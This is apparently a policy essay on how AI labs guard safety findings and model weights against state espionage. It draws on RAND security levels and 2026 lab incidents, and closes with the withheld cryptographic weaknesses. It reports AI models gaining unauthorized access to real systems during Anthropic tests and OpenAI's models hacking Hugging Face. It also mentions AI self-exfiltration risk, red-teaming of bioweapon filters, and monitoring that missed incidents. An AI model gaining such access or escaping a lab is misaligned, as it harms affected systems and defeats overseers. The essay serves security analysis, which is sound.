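| Workplace | No wireless internet or outside devices; searches on leaving | An isolated building that meets US standards for highly classified intelligence; possibly housing on site |
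| Moving between projects | Separate permission for each compartment | One top compartment at a time, with a possible waiting period before a transfer |

Researchers at leading AI companies are used to publishing, attending conferences and working from home. At ISL5 they could discuss a protected technique with colleagues only inside the secure area, even over lunch. RAND expects both levels to change how a company operates, and thinks some of the measures may need the government's help.

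Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that a lab needed shielded rooms and protection against eavesdropping through windows, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential. Participants generally agreed that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

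### How long the protection would last

ISL4 is supposed to stop "most" standard operations, but a state may try more than once. RAND makes this point about its feasibility scores, which estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds. If, for example, a lab's defenses stopped nine out of ten OC4 operations and a state made ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten would fail is about 35 percent (0.9^10).

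The lab also has to guess how badly a state wants a finding. A foreign government that has never heard of the finding won't spend $1 billion looking for it, so ISL4 may be enough. If the government learns that the finding exists and expects to gain a great deal from it, ISL4 may be far too weak. The announcement about weak cryptography may therefore have raised the security level the withheld methods need.

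Delay is easier to achieve than permanent secrecy. RAND describes an OC4 operation as lasting about a year. If a finding matters for only six months, a state that has no access to the lab on the day of the discovery may get it too late to benefit. But a state that already has an agent on the staff or control of a researcher's computer may get it within days.

High security also takes time to set up. RAND advises any company that might need ISL3 or above within a few years to start preparing its buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks in advance. A lab that discovers something dangerous can immediately limit it to a few people, but it can't build a shielded office or vet its employees in a week. In the meantime, it has to rely on its existing security.

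The insight levels apply to theft and leaks, so even ISL5 would not prevent a rival from making the discovery independently.

### Which safety findings the scale fits

RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight fits safety training methods well, and it also fits some other safety findings. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues coded the workshop discussions, they counted ways to evaluate training results as part of the subject and noted that it is important to know what doesn't work. An evaluation that helps a developer choose between two training methods would qualify, and so might a failed experiment that saves a rival months of work.

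Measurements of dangerous capabilities are a poor fit, because knowing them doesn't improve an AI system. But a state might want the withheld attacks on cryptography more than any training technique, because it could use them for spying without first building an AI model.

The scale is still useful for these findings, because they can leak by many of the same routes as technical know-how. But the experts judged the threats and defenses with know-how in mind, and nobody has tested whether their answers hold for a file that contains a working cyberattack. Such a file may be easier to keep secret than an idea, if only a few people need it and they never have to teach it to others.

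Interpretability tools count as algorithmic insights if they lead to better model designs, but otherwise may not. A lab would have to predict which of its tools will lead to better designs before deciding how closely to guard them.

### Whether anyone can build level five

In 2024 RAND said that reaching the top security level for model weights was "currently not possible". It thought a lab would probably need help from the national security community and that some necessary equipment did not yet exist. Some of the experts it interviewed thought level three was enough to stop any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

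The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of security specialists, has since begun to work out what level five would involve. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim to make level five possible by 2028 or 2029. They want a prepared lab to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features before they finalize their designs.

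Researchers at such a lab would work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The model weights would be kept in even more isolated sections called weight enclaves. Each enclave would be confined to a single site, with a physical limit on how much data could leave. Anyone using the network would have to be in a shielded area with no wireless devices and usually no windows. At least two people with the highest level of vetting would have to be present at all times, and everyone else would need an escort.

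The draft's protections cover both model weights and AI research that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities. That research would include some safety findings. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI are among the people thanked for contributing, though this doesn't mean they or their companies endorse all of the draft.

Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, because it lacks a government's access to records and intelligence. They also don't know whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state, or whether software can reliably detect malicious content hidden in outside data. The vetting problem is especially serious for findings, because an employee can remember a finding and pass it on despite limits on copying.

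RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic. It proposes data centers that protect AI models from advanced states, and concludes that companies can build them now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with devices that pass data in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as intended.

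The proposed data centers don't settle the dispute about findings, because they run finished models. That task needs few people, and engineers can define it precisely. Researchers, however, have to argue about ideas, try things that may not work and explain the results to one another. A state that couldn't get into the data center could still approach the people who discovered how to train the model.

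Companies may not pay for level five even if it is possible. Sella Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's scales, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't produce it without help and proposes a national effort. A company with strict security has to pay for all of it and accept slower research, while much of the harm from a theft may fall on other people. A lab that accepts the restrictions alone may also fall behind its competitors.

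### The cost to safety research

Strict security would slow down the researchers who produce safety findings as well as the spies who want them. In interpretability, for example, a researcher who wants to know why a model gave a deceptive answer may examine part of its internal activity, write a few lines of code, look at the result and revise the code, many times a day. This requires direct access to the weights. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the work would take place inside a weight enclave, where interactive coding is prohibited. The lab would have to test and approve every piece of code before it ran there.

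The researcher could develop the method on a less sensitive model outside the enclave and bring in only the finished program. That would help with routine measurements, but much less with a failure that appears only in the most advanced model, where the researcher doesn't know in advance what to look for.

Datasets from universities and other outside groups would take longer to arrive, because the lab would have to isolate them and screen them for hidden attacks. People would also have to wait to be vetted. At ISL5, access to the most sensitive insights may be limited to people cleared by a single country, and the insights would not be routinely shared with foreign governments or foreign nationals on staff. A lab might then be unable to show a worrying result to the employee best qualified to explain it, or to a safety institute in an allied country.

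Compartments can also hide a danger from the people whose job is to find it. Suppose one team knows that a model received an unusual kind of training, and another sees the model behave strangely in a test. They might not recognize the cause unless they share what they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and that the ban on working in more than one top compartment is especially hard on them. Daniel Kokotajlo fears that a small group inside a secretive company will wrongly conclude that its system is safe. That mistake would be more likely if each member of the group saw only part of the evidence.

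A company that reviews every paper for sensitive techniques before publication can also use that review to delay a paper that is merely embarrassing. The whistleblower protections that a lab should have from ISL2 upward may help, but an employee in a closed compartment has few colleagues who are allowed to hear the complaint.

Supporters of strict security answer that it gives safety researchers more time. According to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the task force aims in part to contain the risk of losing control of AI so that researchers can develop ways to align it. Many of the defenses against foreign spies would also hinder an AI model that tried to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab, so the isolation would be a safety measure even if no rival state wanted the findings.

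Neither of RAND's studies measures how much the restrictions slow research, so it is hard to say which effect is larger. If strict compartments slowed a safety team by a quarter for two years, the team would lose six months of work. A six-month head start over a rival would make up for that only if the lab used the time for safety work.

A lab can reduce the burden by applying the strictest rules to fewer findings and lifting them when a finding loses its value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest tighter compartments for techniques that will stay valuable for a long time or that work in many kinds of model. Strict rules would be least burdensome for findings that few safety researchers need, such as the details of a cyberattack. They would be hard to sustain for a training method that every safety team should be using, because each additional person who learned it would need the same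 vetting, secure building and limits on travel and conversation.

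## How secure the leading labs are now

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep ordinary criminals away from their models but would struggle to keep out a capable state. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights. That level should stop criminal groups, but not most routine operations by a leading state. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

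Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", the third level on RAND's scale for securing model weights. Rosen thinks they need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow their work on new models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She also wants the US government to help with classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

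Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, blamed the companies more directly. She said their spending on cybersecurity did not match the risks they describe, and that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. That lack of access makes the exact rating less certain, since an outsider can't easily see how many accounts can reach the weights or what the monitoring software would catch. But an outsider could also miss a forgotten account or a badly configured server, so it doesn't show that the rating is too low. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

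Whether Anthropic is slightly above or slightly below level three makes little difference to the argument about rival states, because the reviewers would have to be wrong by about a whole level before the company could expect to stop a routine state operation. In its reported reply, Anthropic did not claim they were that far off. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an earlier outside report, which also concluded that neither data centers nor the labs could prevent a state from stealing model weights.

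### What Anthropic says about its own defenses

Anthropic had acknowledged much of this in August, in a 186-page risk report covering events up to July 15. According to Faisal, it wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which include its current leading models. It described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that use a new chain of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor. An attacker might use one flaw to take over an employee's laptop and another to get from the laptop to a server.

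"Out of scope" means that Anthropic doesn't claim to stop these attackers, not that it expects them to succeed. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it. Its statement about itself is good evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. Its statement about other developers is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their networks and the comparison makes its own position look better.

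The exclusion of insiders matters more for safety findings than that of zero-days. A state may need to exploit several unknown flaws to reach the servers that hold a model's weights, but it can get a finding from one employee who agrees to talk. RAND expects a lab at level three to cope with insiders, so the exclusion is consistent with a rating just below that level. Anthropic may use "sophisticated" to mean someone with unusual access or a state's help. No one has shown that Linwei Ding had either, and Google still took 19 months to discover his main theft.

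Anthropic also has its own security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and says its most powerful models have ASL-3 protections. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects that these will keep the models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It adds that it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

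ASL-3 and RAND's level three are separate standards despite the shared number. A company could protect its weights against most attackers, which is the aim of ASL-3, and still fall short of RAND's third level, so the reported rating doesn't prove that Anthropic has broken its own commitment. Anthropic could also meet that commitment in full and still be vulnerable to Chinese intelligence, because "most attackers" need not include the most capable ones.

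Outsiders have little means of checking either claim. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. Anthropic has since committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, and it plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments can support such access. These evaluators could examine systems that RAND had to judge from outside. They would also add to the number of people with access to sensitive information, so the company would have to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

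Anthropic's record in 2026 gives some reason to want that check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company ran those exchanges over eleven months. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The filters are meant to prevent misuse rather than theft, but a company that can overlook a missing safeguard for most of a year may also overlook an account that copies research documents.

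In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner's test environment had been mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents in an investigation it began only after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute, since the models didn't have to break out of anything. But its monitoring missed the incidents because, for most evaluations, it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records, after the tests had ended.

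### The security push that began in April

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to harden defenses, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company explained why in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31. Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using far more autonomous AI agents than existing controls could handle. The company had concluded that its exposure was "growing faster than our defenses".

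About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped most new feature work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. That is a large effort for a company still at about level three, though part of it went into reliability and privacy.

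Some of Anthropic's security measures protect model weights more than safety findings. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. These measures do little to protect a finding that a researcher has described in a slide presentation, because the presentation may never be on a computing cluster and colleagues need to read it.

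Other changes help protect both model weights and research notes. Anthropic's internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so an intruder who takes over one service can't move as easily to the next. Anthropic also collects more information about activity on its machines, which gives its security team a better chance of noticing unusual behavior.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets January 1, 2027 as the date by which Anthropic wants comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development. AI systems would search these records for signs of theft, sabotage or worrying behavior by employees and AI models. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state. Such searches could expose someone like Ding much sooner, particularly if the AI systems connect small actions that look harmless separately. But the records would not capture a conversation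 over dinner, and they would put a large amount of information about the company's research in one system, making the records themselves worth stealing.

Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of the key security improvements on its roadmap by July 1, 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of its data centers and the security of the platforms its software runs on. The roadmap defines security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of AI models. That definition does not cover research findings, although many of the improvements would presumably protect them too.

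These dates are late by Anthropic's own forecast. It thinks AI systems could plausibly automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for the main security goal is several months later. If the forecast is right, Anthropic's research will become much more valuable before the company has met all its goals.

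Anthropic has also studied how it would operate under far stricter security. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It then built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and ran real workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity. The October update gives no figure for that loss. The prototypes focused on computing and left out the physical security a fully isolated site would need.

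Anthropic plans to soon run some inference systems, which produce a finished model's answers, in isolated environments. This fits RAND's view that companies can already build highly secure data centers for finished models, but the plan would not isolate the researchers who make safety findings.

Anthropic also attacks some of its own defenses to test them. Since developing Mythos Preview, it has used its models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and evaluates AI. It has built an automated system that tries to defeat its bioweapon filters. Across 24 combinations of question and filter, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, whereas the human competitions had taken weeks or months. Neither exercise measures how hard it would be to steal a research document, but a similar system might be able to test that.

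### Guarding against spies on the staff

The labs have also begun to hire people who know how spies work. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, according to a Financial Times article summarized by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on its board.

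OpenAI has also changed its offices. It closes off some areas with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it keeps private meeting rooms apart from those open to visitors, with different access rules. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. The company told a newspaper that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider threats. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Roy Blunt, a former senator. It warned in a securities filing that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join, so vetting them only at hiring isn't enough.

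These measures address the use of people to obtain secrets, the danger that most worried the experts in RAND's study of algorithmic insights. They are also the most relevant to findings, because walls and locked doors can keep conversations private, which limits on outgoing data can't do. A former intelligence officer may recognize an approach by a foreign service that an engineer would mistake for a job offer.

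But a restricted building provides only part of the compartmentalization RAND describes. It keeps a finding from the company's other employees, but a spy who works inside can still hear what the researchers there discuss. To limit what that spy learns, the lab would also need compartments inside the building.

The September 2026 incident at OpenAI shows both the limits and the value of the new measures. An engineer allegedly planted the recorder in a conference room more than a year after Mahairas took over corporate security, but the company found it within a few days. Google took far longer to catch Ding, although a physical device is easier to recognize than copied text.

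Closer monitoring can also deter honest employees from reporting dangers. A researcher who gathers internal test results to warn the board about a dangerous model may leave much the same records as one collecting them for a foreign government. A lab that wants staff to report dangers needs a way for them to do so without triggering an espionage investigation.

### From weights to findings

The fear in December 2026 was mainly that model weights would be stolen. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), this would let hostile groups run the models without some of the developers' safety mechanisms. The ratings measure protection against that theft, not protection of algorithmic insights, which RAND rates on a separate scale.

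RAND builds the protection of insights on top of the protection of weights, so a company that has not fully reached level three for its weights has probably not reached level four for its insights, including its findings.

Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. It shares the complete version with all full-time employees, with good reason, since many departments have to work together to meet the goals. But a foreign intelligence service that wanted the missing passages would need the help of only one employee, in any department. If Anthropic shared a safety finding as widely, leaving it out of a paper would do little to keep it from a state.

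A lab can protect a few findings much better than its overall rating suggests. Suppose a dozen people know about a result and keep the only written copy on a computer with no network connection. An intruder on the main network couldn't read it, and a spy elsewhere in the company might not know it existed. An attacker could still use the company's general weaknesses to identify the dozen people from calendars and messages, then approach one of them or listen through a compromised phone. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted internal access to their cryptographic discoveries, which should help in the same way.

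Internal security matters most for research on models that outsiders can't use. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a system called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rival can't study such a model through a customer account, so keeping findings about it secret depends more on Anthropic's own security.

Attackers are improving as well. In September, someone used Claude to break into ChatGPT as part of a bug-hunting program (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). RAND grades attackers partly by how many people are involved. If AI lets ten people do the work of a hundred, a lab may have to improve its defenses just to stay at the same level of security.

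This is an immediate problem for the cryptographic discoveries. The companies have reason to keep the methods behind them secret at least until they switch to safer standards in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's main security deadline falls at the end of that period, so it will have to guard the methods while still strengthening its defenses.

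## Which findings are worth withholding

A lab with imperfect security can still delay a rival by withholding a finding. The delay lasts until spies steal the finding or the rival gets it some other way. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what other people could have done with the finding in the meantime.

### How long a head start lasts

Let h be the yearly rate at which a rival steals the finding, and r the yearly rate at which it gets the finding without theft, such as through its own research, a lab's former employee or a study of the lab's products. If h is 2 and theft is the only way to get the finding, the rival would have it after six months on average. The head start ends as soon as the rival gets the finding by either route.

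If both rates are constant and independent of each other, the chance that the rival still lacks the finding after t years is e^(−ht) × e^(−rt), or e^(−(h + r)t). The expected head start is then 1/(h + r) years. Better security lowers h but leaves r unchanged, so even perfect security cannot raise the expected head start above 1/r years.

The table shows this calculation for two findings. A rival would need one year on average to get the first without theft, and five years to get the second. The rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real lab.

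| | Weak security (h = 2) | Strong security (h = 0.1) | No theft (h = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to rediscover (r = 1) | 4 months | About 11 months | 12 months |
| Hard to rediscover (r = 0.2) | About 5.5 months | 40 months | 60 months |

Strong security extends the head start by about seven months for the easy finding and nearly three years for the hard one. Strict protection therefore makes most sense for findings that a rival would need years to reach. If security is weak, a finding's difficulty hardly matters, because a spy will probably steal it within months either way.

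A theft rate of 0.1 is very low. One proposed definition of "state-proof" security requires an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal a model's weights over two years. That corresponds to a rate between about 0.05 and 0.11. A lab that met this standard for its weights would probably still have a higher theft rate for its findings, because findings are smaller and more people have to know them.

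The value of h depends heavily on how many people know the finding. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance per year of passing it to the rival. Then h is about 0.1 if 10 people know it and about 2 if 200 do. On these assumptions, a lab that lets 200 people use a finding fits the table's weak-security case, even if nobody can break into its computers.

### Limits of the formula

Real rates change over time. For example, Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the HAWK signature scheme had survived two years of expert review before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working largely on its own, found the weakness behind Anthropic's attack in about 60 hours. A rival that relied on human experts might have taken many years to find it, while one with a comparable model might have needed a week. For findings that AI models make, r may be close to zero until the rival trains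 a good enough model, and then rise sharply.

The theft rate is uneven as well, since it depends on whether a state already has an agent inside the lab.

The rates of theft and rediscovery can also rise together. If a government hears that a lab has found something important, it can assign spies to steal the finding and researchers to rediscover it. Even a failed theft may give those researchers a hint about which approach works.

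Head starts also vary widely around the average. For the hard finding under strong security, the expected head start is 40 months, but it has a 14 percent chance of ending within the first six. If a lab needs secrecy only until a certain date, such as the day it finishes repairing a flaw, it should estimate how likely the secret is to last until then rather than rely on the average.

### What other people lose

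Withholding a finding stops being useful once the rival has it, but other labs, universities, outside evaluators and governments have to do without the finding for as long as the lab stays silent.

Suppose a lab withholds a finding for two years. If its security is weak and the finding is easy to discover, the rival lacks it for an average of only 4 of the 24 months. For secrecy to be worthwhile, the benefit of each month the rival goes without the finding must then be at least six times the harm of each month everyone else goes without it. If security is strong and the finding is hard to discover, the rival lacks it for about 18 months, and the monthly benefit has to be only a third larger than the monthly harm. This overstates the harm if other researchers make the same discovery in that time. But a lab that doesn't notice a theft may keep withholding the finding for years after the benefit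 has ended.

For some findings, the rival's own ignorance belongs among the costs, because its less safe systems endanger other countries too.

A lab can reduce the downside of withholding a finding by sharing it with a few outsiders it trusts, but its employees need to know what they may share. A dispute at OpenAI in the fall of 2026 was partly about that. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR released a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

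OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several policy violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

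The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company told her it was for opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. In a letter published on October 8, the three denied leaking to a news site concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or sharply cutting outside auditors' access.

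OpenAI cited its information policies and a loss of trust as reasons for the dismissals, and did not mention rival states. It has not made the specific violations public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company needs control over what its employees send to outsiders, since each additional reader raises the risk of a leak. But employees who believe they could be fired for talking to an auditor will tell the auditor less, even when the company has invited the audit. A written list of what an auditor may see, with a named person to approve anything else, would reduce both problems.

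### Five ways to handle a finding

A lab can publish a finding in full, delay publication, redact the dangerous details, or share the finding with only a few parties. It can also guard the finding at ISL4 or above, where RAND expects a lab to stop most routine operations by leading states. It can combine these options, for example by warning a few companies now and publishing in three months.

Withholding a finding does less harm if people can protect themselves without reading it. A bank can replace weak cryptography on the government's advice without knowing how the attack works, but a developer can't use a safety training method it has never seen.

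The table applies this to four kinds of finding.

| Finding | Publish | Delay | Redact | Share with a few parties | Guard at ISL4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General training method | Usually best | Sensible if it also makes models much more capable | Hinders criminals more than states | Leaves most developers without it | Too many employees need it |
| Evaluation design | Good for the method, bad for the test questions | Little gain | Usually best, with the questions kept private | Necessary, so that outsiders can check results | Keeps out the people who should run the test |
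| Failure in deployed models | Best once a fix exists | Useful while developers work on a fix | Useful for the exact inputs that cause the failure | Best first step | Leaves users exposed |
| Recipe for a dangerous capability | Hard to justify | Useful only if a defense is on the way | Can tell the public that the capability exists | Only with people who can build a defense | Best for the recipe itself |

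### Training methods and evaluations

Suppose a lab invents a training method that, like RLHF, makes models both safer and more useful. Perhaps 200 employees need to know how it works, and anyone who uses the product can see that it works. Both h and r are then high, so the lab can expect a head start of only a few months. ISL4 would restrict all 200 people and still leave r high.

Meanwhile, developers everywhere else would train models without the method. A short delay can still be reasonable if the method greatly increases capabilities and the lab will use the extra months to make its own systems safer. Sharing the method privately with the other leading American labs would spread the safety benefit to most of the strongest models. But several hundred more people might then be able to leak it, and universities and smaller companies would still not have it.

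An evaluation is easier to publish in part. A lab that tests whether models give dangerous help with biology can publish how it wrote the questions, how it scored the answers and how its models did, while keeping the questions private. Keeping them private makes sense even without a rival state, because developers might train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and a model could then pass the test without being safe.

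Outside evaluators still need the private questions to check a lab's results or to compare models from different companies. If the lab kept the questions in an ISL4 compartment, it would have to bring those evaluators inside or rely on its own staff to check its claims. An evaluation needs stricter protection if its tasks could teach a model to do harm. For example, a lab should protect a large set of realistic hacking exercises with solutions about as strictly as a finished attack.

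### Failures in deployed models

A lab might find a type of request that makes its released model ignore its safety rules, and suspect that competitors' models have the same flaw. Thousands of outsiders are already trying such requests, so r is high, and keeping quiet leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Limiting the finding to a few employees would also slow the repair.

The lab can instead handle the failure much as researchers handle a software flaw, by warning the affected developers privately and agreeing with them on a publication date. It can leave out the exact requests if some models are still vulnerable. A fixed date matters because a company embarrassed by a failure has a reason to keep asking for more time. If nobody knows how to fix the failure, publication still lets customers avoid the riskiest uses and other researchers look for a solution.

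Disclosure can also lead other labs to find similar problems. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check for unauthorized access by its models. If OpenAI had stayed silent to keep the information from China, Anthropic might have taken longer to notice its own problem.

### Recipes for dangerous capabilities

A recipe is a complete set of instructions for doing serious harm, such as a working attack on a power grid that a model devised during a safety test. Very few people need to read it to defend themselves, so withholding it does little harm. A dozen people may be enough to study the attack and warn the grid's operators, and it is practical to vet a group that small strictly and have them work in a secure room. ISL4 or ISL5 is easiest to justify for this kind of finding.

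The lab can still publish the fact that its model can devise such attacks. Regulators and customers need to know that, and it helps an attacker much less than the instructions would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some algorithmic insights might also lower barriers to dangerous capabilities, so a lab may occasionally need to withhold a training technique too.

In some cases the lab could record the test result and delete the instructions, so a spy would have no file to steal. But anyone who steals the model's weights, or gets around its safeguards, might get the model to work out the instructions again. Keeping the instructions secret therefore requires protecting the model too, and the leading labs reportedly protect their weights at about level three.

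Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have recognized this problem with the cryptographic weaknesses they disclosed on December 5, 2026. They are restricting access to the findings and also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### The withheld cryptographic weaknesses

In 2026, Anthropic handled three sets of cryptographic findings differently. In July it published its attack on HAWK, a scheme that was still a candidate in a US standards process and that nobody depended on. Birch reports that the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key for the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme, so publication removed a danger before it could affect anyone.

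In November, Anthropic had results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that includes some of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it showed them to the US government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, and published them on November 30. Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack in these results would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten systems in use today. Scrutiny by other researchers was more valuable than secrecy because there was no immediate danger.

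Anthropic and OpenAI treated the weaknesses announced on December 5 differently because those weaknesses affect cryptography that people rely on now. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Goldwasser also supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess and respond to a discovery, but she doubts that a handful of labs, or a single country, can contain mathematical discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography.

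### What outsiders could work out

The companies withheld their methods, but outsiders had begun to guess at the discoveries before any official announcement. In October, Birch found it conspicuous that a list of 376 mathematical papers from OpenAI included nothing on cryptography. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, inferred from who had joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group that its founders expected results about public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

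On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but did not make clear whether it meant Anthropic's lattice papers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was a separate discovery, both new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms but said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

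According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The companies then said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, not in faulty software, and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. The NSA also published a list of encryption methods that operators of sensitive US systems should remove. Matishak and Martin note that the agency did not call any of them broken and that none is approved for US national security systems. A foreign cryptographer could still use the list as a starting point.

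A rival's researchers now know that a solution exists, roughly where to look, and that AI models found it at two companies, although none of this amounts to an attack. The rival's spies know which companies have the methods. The announcements therefore probably raised both r and h.

Silence would have given organizations less reason to hurry, and because of the rumors, it might not have kept the discovery's existence secret for long. But the announcements also confused people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, while the price of bitcoin plunged.

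Partial disclosure also makes it harder for organizations to weigh one risk against another. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's advice to hurry, because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Two days earlier, Anthropic had said that its lattice results lowered its long-term confidence in one family of these algorithms. A company deciding whether to switch doesn't know what the weakness in its current system is, so it can't weigh that weakness against the doubt about the new algorithms and has to trust the labs and the government.

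### How long the secret has to last

Even so, withholding the methods looks justified for now. Defenders can act on the advice to switch, and knowing how the attack works would help them little. How well withholding them works depends on how long the switch takes.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish by the middle of 2027, about seven months after the announcement. At the rates used for the hard finding under strong security (r = 0.2 and h = 0.1), the secret would have an 84 percent chance of lasting that long. With weak security (h = 2), the chance would be about 28 percent. These figures are again illustrative, and r could be higher than 0.2 for any rival with a comparable model, since two companies made the discovery independently.

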